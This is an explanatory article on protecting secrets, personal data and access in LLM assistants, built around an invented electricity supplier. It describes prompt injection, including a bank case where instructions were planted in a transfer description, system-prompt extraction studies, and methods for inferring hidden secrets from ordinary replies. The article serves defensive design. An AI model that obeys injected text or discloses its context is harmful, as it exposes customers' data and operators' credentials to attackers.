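# Protecting secrets, personal data and access in LLM deployments: roles, permissions, logging and escalation

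## What an assistant holds and who can act through it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly calculating which fragment is likely to come next and adding it. Companies turn LLMs into assistants by surrounding them with ordinary software that supplies instructions, fetches documents and carries out actions in other systems. Such an assistant can read customer records, use its operator's passwords and act for thousands of people in a day. Protecting it means controlling what it can reveal, to whom, and what a person can make it do. Much of the theory comes from 1970s research on computers that many people shared.

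The running example is an invented electricity supplier, and all figures about it are fictitious. Its assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month. Customers write to the assistant after logging in to the website, call-centre staff use it while on the phone with customers, and supervisors use it to review cases and settle disputed refunds. The assistant has five tools, which let it read an account, search the supplier's documents, change the bank details on an account, issue a refund and send an email.

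### The parts of a deployment

The model keeps nothing between answers. Training fixed its internal numbers, and customers' messages do not change them. Anything it can use about a particular customer comes from the context window, which is all the text the model reads for one answer. The supplier's own software (the application) assembles that text afresh each time. The text starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and is normally hidden from users. The messages so far, passages from documents and the results of earlier actions follow.

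Each piece of text in the model's input has a message role, a label (system, developer, user or tool) that shows where the text came from. Model developers train models to give a system message more weight than a tool result. But the label is part of the same input as the text, and no built-in mechanism forces the model to treat the text according to its label.

A tool call is a structured request by the model that other software carries out. For a refund, the model writes the tool's name, an account number and an amount, and the application reads this and contacts the payment system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, defines a tool invocation broadly enough to cover any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, send or compute something, so looking up an account raises a question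 of permission just as paying out money does.

Document search finds passages that resemble the question and places them in the context window. It needs an index, which is in effect a second copy of the documents. Memory holds notes that are kept after a conversation ends, such as a customer's preferred language. Logs record what happened. People tend to forget that the application also stores the conversation history, which it has to send again with every new message because the model retains nothing.

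| Part | What it handles | Does it store data? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the context window, writes text and tool calls | No, though a company that hosts the model may keep its own copy of requests |
| System prompt | The supplier's instructions | Yes, as a configuration file that the application sends again for each answer |
| Context window | Everything the model reads for one answer | Only while the model produces the answer |
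| Message roles | Labels on pieces of text | No |
| Conversation history | Messages and tool results so far | Yes |
| Document search | Passages and the index | Yes |
| Tools | Requests and results | No, but the account, payment and mail systems behind them do |
| Memory | Notes for later conversations | Yes |
| Logs | Messages, tool calls, errors | Yes |

### One refund request

Suppose a customer's March bill came to €212 because of a wrong meter reading, and the correct sum was €148.

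1. She logs in and asks for the difference. She types her account number and, although nobody asked for it, her bank account number. The application saves the message in the conversation history and again in the log.
2. The application builds the context window from the system prompt, a memory note from January and the new message, and sends it to the company that hosts the model. That company now has a copy too, for a moment or for longer, depending on its terms.
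3. The model requests the account record. The account system returns her name, address, tariff, payments and bank details, and the whole record goes into the history, the log and the next context window. The question needed only the bill and the meter readings.
4. The model searches the documents for the refund rules. It words the query itself, and if it includes her name and address, the search service's log holds those as well.
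5. The model requests a refund of €64. The payment system pays it and makes its own entry, which the supplier needs for its accounts.
6. The model sends a confirming email, and a copy stays in the supplier's mail system. The application writes a new memory note: disputed March reading, refund paid.

After each tool call, the application sends the model everything so far, including the new result. Four tool calls and a closing reply take five requests, so the customer's bank account number, which she volunteered, reaches the model's host five times. Her details were in the account system at the start, but by the end some of them may be in seven more places: the history, the log, the search service, the payment system, the mail system, the memory and the model's host.

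### What needs protecting, and from what

The trace contains three things worth protecting: secrets, personal data and access. A secret is information whose disclosure gives someone access or an advantage. The supplier's clearest example is the credential its software uses to log in to the payment system. A credential is a secret that proves identity to a system. A fraud rule, such as the refund size below which nobody checks, is also a secret because a thief could profit from knowing it. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which covers nearly everything in the customer's record. Access is the ability to do something, and an attacker can abuse it without learning any secret. For example, an attacker could get the assistant to put a new bank account on a stranger's file without seeing a password.

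Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, divide security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and unauthorised denial of use, which includes crashing the machine. They add that the intruder may well be an otherwise legitimate user. For an assistant, a slightly different division is more useful. Disclosure means a secret or personal data reaches someone who should not have it. An unauthorised action is a refund, email or record change that nobody entitled to request it asked for. Loss of the record means nobody can later establish who caused an action or what the assistant had read when it acted.

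Surapani and colleagues include loss of the record among their six threats, meaning that no one can trace an action back to a human sponsor, a policy and a scope. Saltzer and Schroeder compare a mechanism that only records a breach to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy cabinet. The thief gets the papers, but the owner finds out. They doubted how well this carries over to computers, because a clever attacker can undo the traces. A log therefore needs its own protection, especially because a log detailed enough to explain a disputed refund also contains the customer's personal data.

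### Identity, permission and checking

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that person or program may do what is requested. Either can fail while the other works. If a system lets a correctly logged-in customer read her neighbour's bill, authentication has worked but authorisation has failed.

A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority counts in such a decision. Surapani and colleagues arrange principals in five layers: the human user, the organisation that operates the assistant, the main model, any helper models, and the systems at the far end of the tools. At the supplier, human users have different rights. A customer should be able to reach her own account, a member of staff the accounts of callers, and a supervisor the cases that staff pass up. Authority should shrink with each layer down. In practice, an assistant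 often holds one broad credential that serves everybody, so it can become a confused deputy, a program with wide authority that someone without that authority gets to use it.

Two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) address this. The first, least privilege, requires every program and user to work with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. For the refund above, the assistant needed to read one bill and its meter readings, find the refund rules, pay one sum to one customer and write to her. It did not need the tool that changes bank details. Choosing an assistant's permissions in advance is difficult. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list its permissions in advance, whereas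 an assistant's task is known only once the user writes it and may change with the next message.

Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder conclude from it that the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and that its designers should be wary of saving time by reusing the results of earlier checks. If a supervisor moves to another department at noon, a permission the application looked up at nine is wrong for the rest of the day.

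Complete mediation is harder when an assistant works through a web browser, because rules about clicks and keystrokes do little to control refunds. Christodorescu and colleagues call this a fuzzy boundary and look for a better level at which to check. Mediation is easier for the supplier because its five tools have names and a refund request includes an account and an amount. Ordinary code can therefore inspect the request at a policy enforcement point before it is carried out.

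The system prompt cannot reliably enforce permissions. If it included an instruction to pay refunds only to the account holder, and the model complied 99 times in 100, the model would break the rule about 1,000 times in 100,000 conversations that tested it. Christodorescu and colleagues note that attackers can search for exactly the inputs that make the model fail, so the failures would not be random.

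### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its operator's or user's instructions. An attacker can type it into the conversation (direct injection) or plant it in a web page, email or database field that the assistant later reads while handling an innocent user's request (indirect injection).

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a case close to that of the invented supplier. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, which sells this kind of security work, so the account is the vendor's own. Testing the assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, they sent a target €0.02 and wrote instructions into the description of the transfer. The target only had to ask about recent transactions for the application to fetch the records, including the description, and place them in the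 context window. The planted text could then lead the assistant to deliver a convincing phishing message. The supplier's account records have the same weakness if they show payment references, because anyone who pays towards a bill can write one.

Prompt injection resembles an older fault, SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and for years attackers typed fragments of it into web forms that pasted the input straight into a query. Parameterised queries fixed this by setting the query's structure first, so that the database treats whatever the visitor typed as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this fix does not transfer to language models because a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next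 token. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) adds that natural language lacks the kind of grammar that lets a parser tell code from data in SQL.

Banning all instructions in retrieved text would not work either. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that tool documentation has to change what the model does, or the model could not use the tool. At the supplier, the refund rules arrive through document search and are meant to shape the answer. They differ from an attack in their author and scope, and the model cannot reliably verify either.

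Developers have tried to supply the missing boundary with training, markers around untrusted text and filters that look for malicious content. Filters struggle because a good attack looks like ordinary correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email about a staff restructuring that asked the reader's assistant to submit an employee's name and address for "compliance" checks. The attack worked in half of the tests, and OpenAI likens spotting such a message to spotting a lie. Published tests also overstated how well many defences worked. Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues designed attacks tailored to each of twelve defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The original tests had used fixed lists of attacks, but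 a real attacker can study the defence first.

Models have since become a good deal better at resisting prompt injection. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for the previous version, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's own tests in 129 browser scenarios produced no successful attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a rate of 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also with fifteen attempts. The post concludes that prevention is impossible in the general case, but that blocking in specific cases is getting much better.

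The rate of successful attacks also varies widely in other measurements, and it does not reach zero everywhere. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, although the attackers could see the full conversation, which few real attackers can. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, reports an average of 19.6% across a group of models that includes older and smaller ones.

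Small success rates matter at the supplier's scale. If 100 people a month each attacked its assistant fifteen times, two would succeed at the Opus 5 rate and twenty at the GPT-5.6 Sol rate. The benchmark was not designed around refunds, so the true numbers could be higher or lower, but this evidence does not support a design that depends on no attack succeeding.

Checks in ordinary code, outside the model, have fared better. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against adaptive attacks, and most of those that still gave protection constrain the system around the model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the only defence that held was a code filter on outgoing replies, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That filter checks what the user receives, so it would not stop the assistant from issuing a refund. Narisetty and colleagues caution that such checks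 still lack a standard, independent test against attackers who know the defence. One such check held in their own trial, but the trial used a single weak model.

These sources advise assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what they can achieve. OpenAI compares the assistant to a human support agent, whom customers will sometimes deceive, so a separate system caps the refunds the agent can give. David C passes on a stricter rule, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, this rule would remove the refund tool from the supplier's assistant as soon as it opened an account record containing a payment reference written by a stranger. The supplier could remove such free-text fields before the model reads the record, or leave them in and use ordinary code to set the recipient and amount of each refund.

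## Why text in a prompt can be recovered

Instructions are harder to protect than actions such as refunds, because the model has to read them to follow them, and it can write out anything it reads. Developers still put passwords, internal rules and staff details in system prompts, often with an instruction to keep them private.

### One sequence of text tokens

When a customer sends a message, the application passes the model's host a list of messages, each with its role. The host's software joins the list into one sequence, adds markers that show where each message begins and which role it has, and cuts the result into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates each new text token from the whole sequence so far.

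Nothing in this process checks whether the person asking is allowed to see a passage. A password in the system prompt feeds into every calculation in the same way as the customer's account number. The supplier needs a model that can copy an account number accurately into a reply, and the same ability lets it copy a password. An instruction never to reveal the password adds more tokens to the sequence. These make the password less likely to appear, often much less likely, but they do not remove it. An operating system checks a file's permissions before it hands over the contents, so a program that fails the check receives nothing, whereas a model already has the password in its input when it processes the instruction not to reveal it.

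The instruction hierarchy is the intended ranking of system text over user text, and of user text over tool results. Developers teach it with training examples in which instructions conflict and the model should follow the higher-ranked one. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, trace the idea to Wallace and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that models often gave system text and user text the same priority, and that training reduced the problem. The trained behavior can still fail on requests unlike those in the training examples. Serpa and colleagues also cite later work by Ye and colleagues, who found that models infer where a text came from by how it sounds instead of relying on its label.

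Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, looked for the cause inside the model. A mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier text token contributes to the next calculation. The model gives each earlier token *i* a score ℓᵢ for how well it matches what the model needs at that moment, and then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

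aᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The exponential widens gaps between scores, so a token that scores one point higher than another gets 2.7 times its weight, and one that scores three points higher gets 20 times. Yang and colleagues measured how attention was divided between the instruction not to reveal the prompt and the attacker's message, using 200,000 test cases on each of three open models. When an attack succeeded, the instruction tended to receive a smaller share, starting with the first text token of the reply. The scores differed only slightly. In one model, tokens with positive scores averaged 0.335 in the attacker's message and 0.242 in the defensive instruction. Most of the difference in attention arose when the exponential turned scores into weights.

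This makes sense, because a model that paid little attention to the user's latest message would be useless as an assistant. A defensive instruction has to compete with text the model needs to attend to. The three models are small, though, with seven or eight billion parameters, and one dates from 2023. Low attention to the instruction was associated with successful attacks, but this doesn't show that it caused them.

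### How often prompts came out

Serpa and colleagues ran the broadest test, called Nevan. They gave the same system prompt to 363 entries from the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. The prompt contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form, including several indirect forms that the prompt listed. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to obtain the code through ordinary user messages. A model counted as captured if the exact code appeared in any reply.

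The agent captured 296 of the 363, or 82%. Of the rest, 17 could not be tested, for instance because they produced only audio, and 50 answered without revealing the code. Techniques prepared before the campaign accounted for 234 of the captures. The agent then worked alone for about five and a half hours and added 59. About 2,700 more conversations, mostly with models that had not revealed the code, produced one more capture.

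Several of the newest flagship models are among the 50, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7. Older versions from the same companies, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, revealed the code. The trend towards resistance is uneven. GPT-5 did not reveal the code, but its successors GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did. An operator that relies on its current model to keep a secret could lose that protection in a routine upgrade.

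The 82% gives little idea of the risk in a typical business deployment, because every catalogue entry counts once, whether it is a flagship or a small model for role-playing games, and several entries are variants of one model. It also records whether a model ever failed over many attempts, not how often it fails. The code had no stated meaning, and Serpa and colleagues note that a model might guard a credit card number more carefully than an unexplained string, but they did not test this.

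Yang and colleagues tested finished products with real prompts. They chose 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze, and sent each application a set of hostile queries, repeating every query ten times. Where they could reach the developer, they asked whether the output matched the real prompt. Otherwise they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten replies contained consistent text and two researchers agreed. They found that 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, with rates from 81% to 93.5% across platforms. Consistent text can still be wrong, so the cases without a developer's confirmation are less certain.

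About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction against disclosure in their prompts. This does not show that such instructions are useless, because the researchers could only read the prompts that leaked. The assumption most favourable to the instructions is that all 136 applications that did not leak had one too. In that case the instructions did help, since every application without one leaked, but about 550 of some 690 applications with one still leaked, or four in five.

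Most of the leaked prompts described only what the application did and how, but 4.7% contained material from private documents, 2.9% contained the developer's personal details, such as a phone number or home address, and 1.6% contained access secrets. Only about 17 applications leaked access secrets, but they partly answer the question that Serpa and colleagues left open, because these were working secrets with an obvious meaning. The prompt of one popular travel planner contained an API key (a password that one program presents to another) for the mapping service Amap. Anyone who obtained the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense.

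A third study, *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is weaker evidence than its reported success on all 41 commercial models suggests. In January 2026, a coding agent questioned the models, making up to 20 attempts on each. The study counted an extraction as successful if the model described its instructions consistently across attempts. Only Grok produced actual prompt text. Twelve other models gave detailed accounts with specific rules, and the remaining 28 gave little beyond a basic identity and generic guidelines. Eleven of the 41 also named the wrong company as their developer, so a model can describe itself consistently and still be wrong.

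The study is more convincing where Zheng and colleagues could compare the recovered text with a known one. They scored similarity of meaning on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The Grok description scored 0.89 against the prompt that its developer, xAI, had published. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the recovered instructions of one helper model scored 0.94 against text taken from the software package. Two other coding tools with public source code scored 0.87 and 0.67. These scores do not measure the share of words recovered, but an attacker who wants to know the rules may not need the exact wording.

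### What the defences achieve

Zheng and colleagues also tested defences on four leading models, using a prompt they had written. Without protection, the average similarity between the recovered text and the real prompt was 0.719. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average by 6%, to 0.676. With this instruction, similarity fell from 0.790 to 0.682 for Grok 4.1 Fast but rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5, from 0.600 to 0.616. A much longer instruction, which described the known kinds of attack and how to respond to each, lowered the average to 0.587.

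Yang and colleagues compared seven published defences on the three small models from their attention analysis, using 200 hostile queries per model. Some of the defences add or rearrange wording in the prompt, for example by including a decoy prompt. PromptKeeper checks the finished reply and suppresses it if the prompt seems to have leaked. PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the written prompt with learned numbers that no longer correspond to readable text. An LLM graded leakage and the quality of answers to ordinary questions, each on a scale of 1 to 10.

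| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of added wording | 5.3 to 7.1 | 6.0 to 7.6 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.5 to 5.9 | 4.0 to 5.6 |
| PromptObfuscation and SysVec | 1.1 to 2.0 | 4.0 to 5.3 |

The defences that stopped most of the leakage also made the assistant worse at its job. PromptKeeper relies on normal answers being statistically similar, but answers to open-ended questions vary too much for that, so it suppressed harmless ones. The learned numbers come from a finite set of example questions and miss some of what a long prompt asks for. Yang and colleagues propose a defence called AREA, which keeps the written prompt and adds a short run of learned numbers after the defensive instruction to draw the model's attention back to it. They report that AREA protects as well as the best alternatives and is more than a third better on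 usability. If the electricity supplier rents its model from a host, it could not install any of the learned defences itself, because they require access to the model's internals.

Screening the incoming question is another option. Yang and colleagues tried DataSentinel, a detector for prompt injection, which caught only 38.3% of the hostile queries. It looks for text meant to divert the model to a different task, and a request for the prompt often contains no such text. A stricter detector could also block legitimate questions. A customer who asks how the supplier decides on refunds may be curious, annoyed or looking for a weakness, and the question could be identical in all three cases. If a detector wrongly blocked 2% of the supplier's 100,000 monthly conversations, that would be 2,000 conversations a month.

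Filters written in ordinary code, such as the one that withstood the attacks in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, can do better for some kinds of secret. A password is a fixed string, so code can search every reply for it, although a simple search might miss a reply that spelled it differently. But the model can express a rule such as "we do not review refunds below a certain size" in any number of ways, so there is no fixed string to search for. Filtering therefore works best on passwords, which should not be in the prompt anyway.

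The instruction to refuse is still worth including, as long as nothing important depends on it. Yang and colleagues believe the added wording failed because its designers had in mind earlier, blunter requests that simple constraints could stop, and attackers have since found better ones. Plenty of people who ask an assistant for its instructions are only curious and will give up after one refusal. The line is also easy to add, and recent models may follow it more reliably than the ones in these tests.

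### Why a lower leak rate is not access control

Access control depends on who is asking. It can show a rule to a supervisor and hide it from a customer, and it gives the same result each time. An instruction to keep the prompt secret doesn't distinguish between users, so a thief has about the same chance of getting the model to reveal the prompt as a supervisor with a good reason to ask.

The risk of a leak also grows with repeated attempts. If a single hostile message has a 1% chance of extracting the prompt, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Every customer's conversation begins with the same system prompt, so one person who extracts it can expose it to everybody by publishing it. People do publish extracted prompts, and Serpa and colleagues point to public collections covering more than 30 AI products, including the coding tools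 Cursor and Devin. A mistaken refund costs the supplier one refund, which it may get back, but it can't recall a published password and can only replace it.

Even if the model never revealed a password in the system prompt, the password would be in too many places. It would have reached the model's host five times during the one refund request, and anyone who edits or reviews the supplier's prompts could read it.

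### From system prompts to hidden context

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common security risks, includes prompt leakage in its 2025 list for LLM applications. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP warns that the prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that developers should not use it as a security control. It sees the main danger as someone having stored a credential in the prompt or left the model to decide who may do what, rather than the disclosure of the wording itself. One of its examples is a bank whose chatbot prompt contains the daily transaction limit. Knowing the limit helps an attacker only if the prompt alone enforces it.

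Yang and colleagues put more weight on the text itself and treat prompts as intellectual property. For many applications in the GPT Store, the prompt is nearly the whole product, and a competitor who obtains it can copy the application. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks that the team reported as medium-severity vulnerabilities. Both positions seem right for the cases they address. A developer who sells a prompt loses something when it leaks. The electricity supplier doesn't sell its prompt, so a rival that learned how its assistant greets customers would gain very little.

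In August 2026 OWASP (2026) published a new edition and replaced the entry with a broader one called Hidden Context Exposure. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, the new entry covers everything in the context window that users do not see, including tool descriptions and policy text retrieved through document search. Invicti quotes the guide's advice to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". The entry moved from seventh to eighth place. A community vote determines three-quarters of the ranking, and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents, used for the first time, determines the rest.

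The wider scope matters for an assistant with tools because the model cannot request a refund unless the context window describes the refund tool, including its name and the details it needs. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, an account of the new category by the training company SecureFlag, describes an attacker who extracts only these descriptions. The attacker gets no password but learns what to ask the model to do and in what form. SecureFlag advises giving the model only the tools that the task needs and keeping notes about roles and authorisation out of their descriptions. Under that advice, the supplier's description of the refund tool would not mention that supervisors can approve larger sums.

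Severity under the new entry ranges from informational to critical, depending on what the hidden text contains and how much the application relies on it staying hidden. Invicti calls exposure an amplifier because attackers who know the rules and tools can make other attacks more precise. Zheng and colleagues similarly call prompt extraction the reconnaissance stage of a longer attack. This is a reason to keep prompts lean and to take more care over the checks behind them.

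### What the supplier can keep in its prompt

Two tests settle most decisions about what belongs in a prompt. A line should come out if the supplier would mind it appearing on its public website. If harm would result from the model ignoring a line, code has to enforce it, and the prompt can at most explain it.

| Item | In the prompt? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, languages, what the assistant is for | Yes | Nothing |
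| Published refund policy | Yes, so that the model can explain it | Code that applies the policy to each refund |
| Tool names and the details each tool needs | Yes, but only for tools this user may use | Code that checks every request |
| "Customers may see only their own account" | Yes, as an explanation | Code that takes the account from the login |
| "Supervisors settle disputed refunds" | Yes, if customers may know it | Code that checks the supervisor's role |
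| Refund size below which nobody checks | No | A setting in the payment software |
| Password for the payment system | No | Storage outside the model, and software that attaches it to approved requests |
| Staff names and private phone numbers | No | A staff directory that the customer assistant cannot search |

Suppose the prompt told the model to pay refunds below €75 without review. A thief who extracted the prompt could claim €74. If the supplier moves the threshold into the payment software, the prompt no longer reveals it, but the thief could still look for it by trying different amounts and seeing which ones go through. A secret can also affect answers in subtler ways without appearing in them. The software should therefore also limit how much each account can receive in a year, so that a thief gains much less from knowing the threshold.

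The supplier can also give each group of users its own instructions and tools instead of sending everyone the same prompt. Customers, call-centre staff and supervisors log in before they reach the assistant, so the application knows which group a person belongs to when it assembles the context window. A customer cannot extract the supervisors' procedures from a conversation that never contained them. For tasks that need different levels of access, OWASP's 2025 entry similarly recommends separate assistants, each with the least privilege its task requires. With separate prompts, the supplier has to maintain three instead of one.

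Some rules would have to be enforced outside the prompt even if models followed instructions perfectly. A model cannot verify that the person writing is the account holder, because the login happened elsewhere and the model receives only text claiming it. It also cannot enforce a limit of €20,000 in refunds a day across all customers, because each conversation starts without information about the others. Only software with access to every refund can enforce that limit.

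## How a secret shapes answers that never state it

Serpa and colleagues counted a model as captured only when the exact code appeared in a reply. A secret can also influence replies that never contain it, for example by making one number rarer than usual or one subject more common. Someone who reads enough replies and has studied how the model normally writes can sometimes infer the secret. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues measured how well this works on eight commercial models.

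### Guessing a fact from ordinary answers

The problem can be described as a game. A challenger gives a model a context that contains a secret. An observer sends a set number of permitted requests, none of which asks for the secret, and sees only the reply text that any user would see. The observer then guesses a fact about the context, such as whether a code starts with 7 or whether a customer's file mentions an illness, and wins if the guess is right.

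The observer prepares beforehand. Anyone can rent the same model, give it an invented secret, send it ordinary requests and record the replies. Because the observer chose the secrets, they know which replies go with which value. During the game, the best guess is the value *b* that makes the observed replies r₁ to rₖ most probable, which means the value with the largest product:

P(r₁ | b) × P(r₂ | b) × … × P(rₖ | b)

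Fairoze and colleagues trained small language models, called decoders, to estimate these probabilities. A single reply may be only slightly more probable under the correct value than under a rival, but these ratios multiply across replies. If each reply is 1.2 times as probable under the correct value, ten replies together are about six times as probable.

### Measuring the leak in bits

Channel entropy is the uncertainty about the secret that remains after the decoder has read the replies. If the decoder gives the correct digit probability *q*, that digit contributes −log₂ *q* bits. Fairoze and colleagues average each digit's contribution over many secrets and add the averages. A decoder that has learned nothing gives every digit a probability of 0.1, or 3.32 bits, so a two-digit secret starts at 6.64 bits. A decoder that is always certain and right scores 0, and one that is confidently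 wrong can score above 6.64.

The table below lists the lowest values for two-digit secrets. The last column converts each value into the probability that such a decoder typically assigns to the correct number. With no leakage, that probability would be 1%.

| Model | Bits left | Probability on the correct number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.06 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.94 | 13% |
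| GPT-5.4 | 3.09 | 12% |
| Grok 4 | 5.21 | 3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.52 | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.62 | 1% |

On both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the best decoders correctly identified the whole two-digit secret in every test. A decoder can do this while assigning the secret a probability of 24%, as long as it assigns each of the other 99 numbers a lower one.

### Results on longer numbers

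All eight models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret, but the observer still recovered four-digit secrets exactly in 82% of cases on Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A blind guess would succeed once in 10,000 tries. On Opus, the observer's success rate was 44% with a fixed set of requests and 82% when it used the digits recovered so far to choose the next request. Adapting the requests did not help on Gemini. No decoder beat chance on Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.4 nano for secrets of four or more digits.

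When the secret was an eight-digit number, the leak was mostly in the first digits. The best decoder for Gemini 3.1 Pro got 41% of the digits right, against 10% by chance, and a decoder could recover the first digit every time. This shortens the search for the number but is not enough to reveal it.

These are the best results from all the requests and decoders that Fairoze and colleagues tried. Requests that made the model produce many numbers as long as the secret leaked by far the most, and open-ended writing leaked almost nothing. An electricity supplier's customers rarely ask for lists of numbers, but an attacker could.

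Another test used 178 messages that real people had sent to a chatbot. The secret was a single digit, and the researchers removed every digit from the replies before decoding them. The decoder still found the secret in 61% of cases on Claude Opus 4.6, against 10% by chance. On GPT-5.4, the length of the reply was the best clue, revealing the digit in 41% of cases. This shows that replies in everyday conversation can leak information about a secret, but a test of one digit over 80 cases does not show that a usable secret could be recovered.

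### Suppression

Suppose an assistant must keep the number 47 confidential and someone asks it for 500 random two-digit numbers. If the model chose evenly, 47 would appear about five times and would be missing from fewer than 1% of such lists, so leaving it out would give it away. Real models do not choose evenly, so the observer first has to learn how often each model normally produces each number.

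Fairoze and colleagues call this systematic avoidance of a protected value suppression, and measure it as

suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the value) / (how often chance would produce it)

A model that writes the protected number once in 400 numbers, instead of once in 100, has a suppression of 0.75. Across the eight models, those that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between models that leak and models that resist. Among the leakiest models the order is unclear, and GPT-5.4 suppressed more than Claude Opus 4.6 but leaked less.

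Better evidence comes from contexts that contained several numbers of the same length, only one of which was protected. Decoders recovered the protected number far above chance on four of the six models, but recovered the unprotected numbers only at chance on all six. So the leak is not just the model repeating numbers it has read.

The wording of the confidentiality instruction also affected how much leaked. On Claude Opus 4.6, a decoder read 64% of the digits under a long formal policy, 43% under the standard instruction and 5% under a single short sentence, probably because a forceful instruction makes the model avoid the value more strictly, which leaves a clearer gap. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked between 66% and 71% under every wording. The drop under short wordings may be partly an artefact, because each decoder was trained only on the standard instruction.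 The test also covered only ten secrets per model.

Longer instructions made direct extraction less successful in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, but they made the number easier to infer on Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who adds more warnings to a prompt may therefore make a secret harder to extract directly but easier to infer.

An appendix by Serpa and colleagues gives some independent support. They asked three newer models to repeat lists of short strings, 20 times with a fragment of the secret code in the list and 20 times without. All three complied every time without the fragment. With it, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused ten times and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro eight times, while Gemini 3.8 Flash never refused. Such a refusal confirms a guess about part of the secret, even though the model is following its instruction.

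### Secret words in stories

A secret word can also shape a text, often by drawing it toward related subjects instead of away from them. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories and tried to pick the one written under a given secret word, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. No story contained the word, but Llama 4 Maverick picked correctly 79% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 78%. When the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about an old stringed instrument and its bow.

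A stronger instruction, to avoid every theme connected with the word, pushed accuracy below half for six of the seven models, including 25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9% for GPT-5.4. Scores that low still leak information about the secret, because a reader who knows the pattern can pick the other story. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding down a highway. Under the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret word was "lighthouse".

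The stronger instruction did help when guessers had no shortlist of candidate words. Given up to 20 attempts to name the word, they succeeded in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one.

Instructions to protect a secret therefore had different effects on words and numbers. With no instruction, stories already drift towards a secret word, and for three of the models the ordinary instruction cut the guesser's accuracy by 20 to 27 percentage points from that baseline. A secret number seems not to affect a list of random numbers unless the model is told to protect it, so the instruction creates most of the signal. This explanation fits both studies, but neither tested it directly.

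Leakage also depended on the type of text. Short jokes did not leak, partly because Opus told the same joke for 11 of the 15 words. Five-paragraph essays leaked clearly only for Llama. An answer about a meter reading leaves the model few choices of subject, so it should leak less than a story, but neither study tested billing answers.

### Personal facts

Customer files contain personal facts as well as numbers. Fairoze and colleagues took 15 facts from one invented user's profile and placed a random selection in Claude Opus 4.6's context while it wrote routine texts such as emails. The observer had to guess whether a given fact had been in the context.

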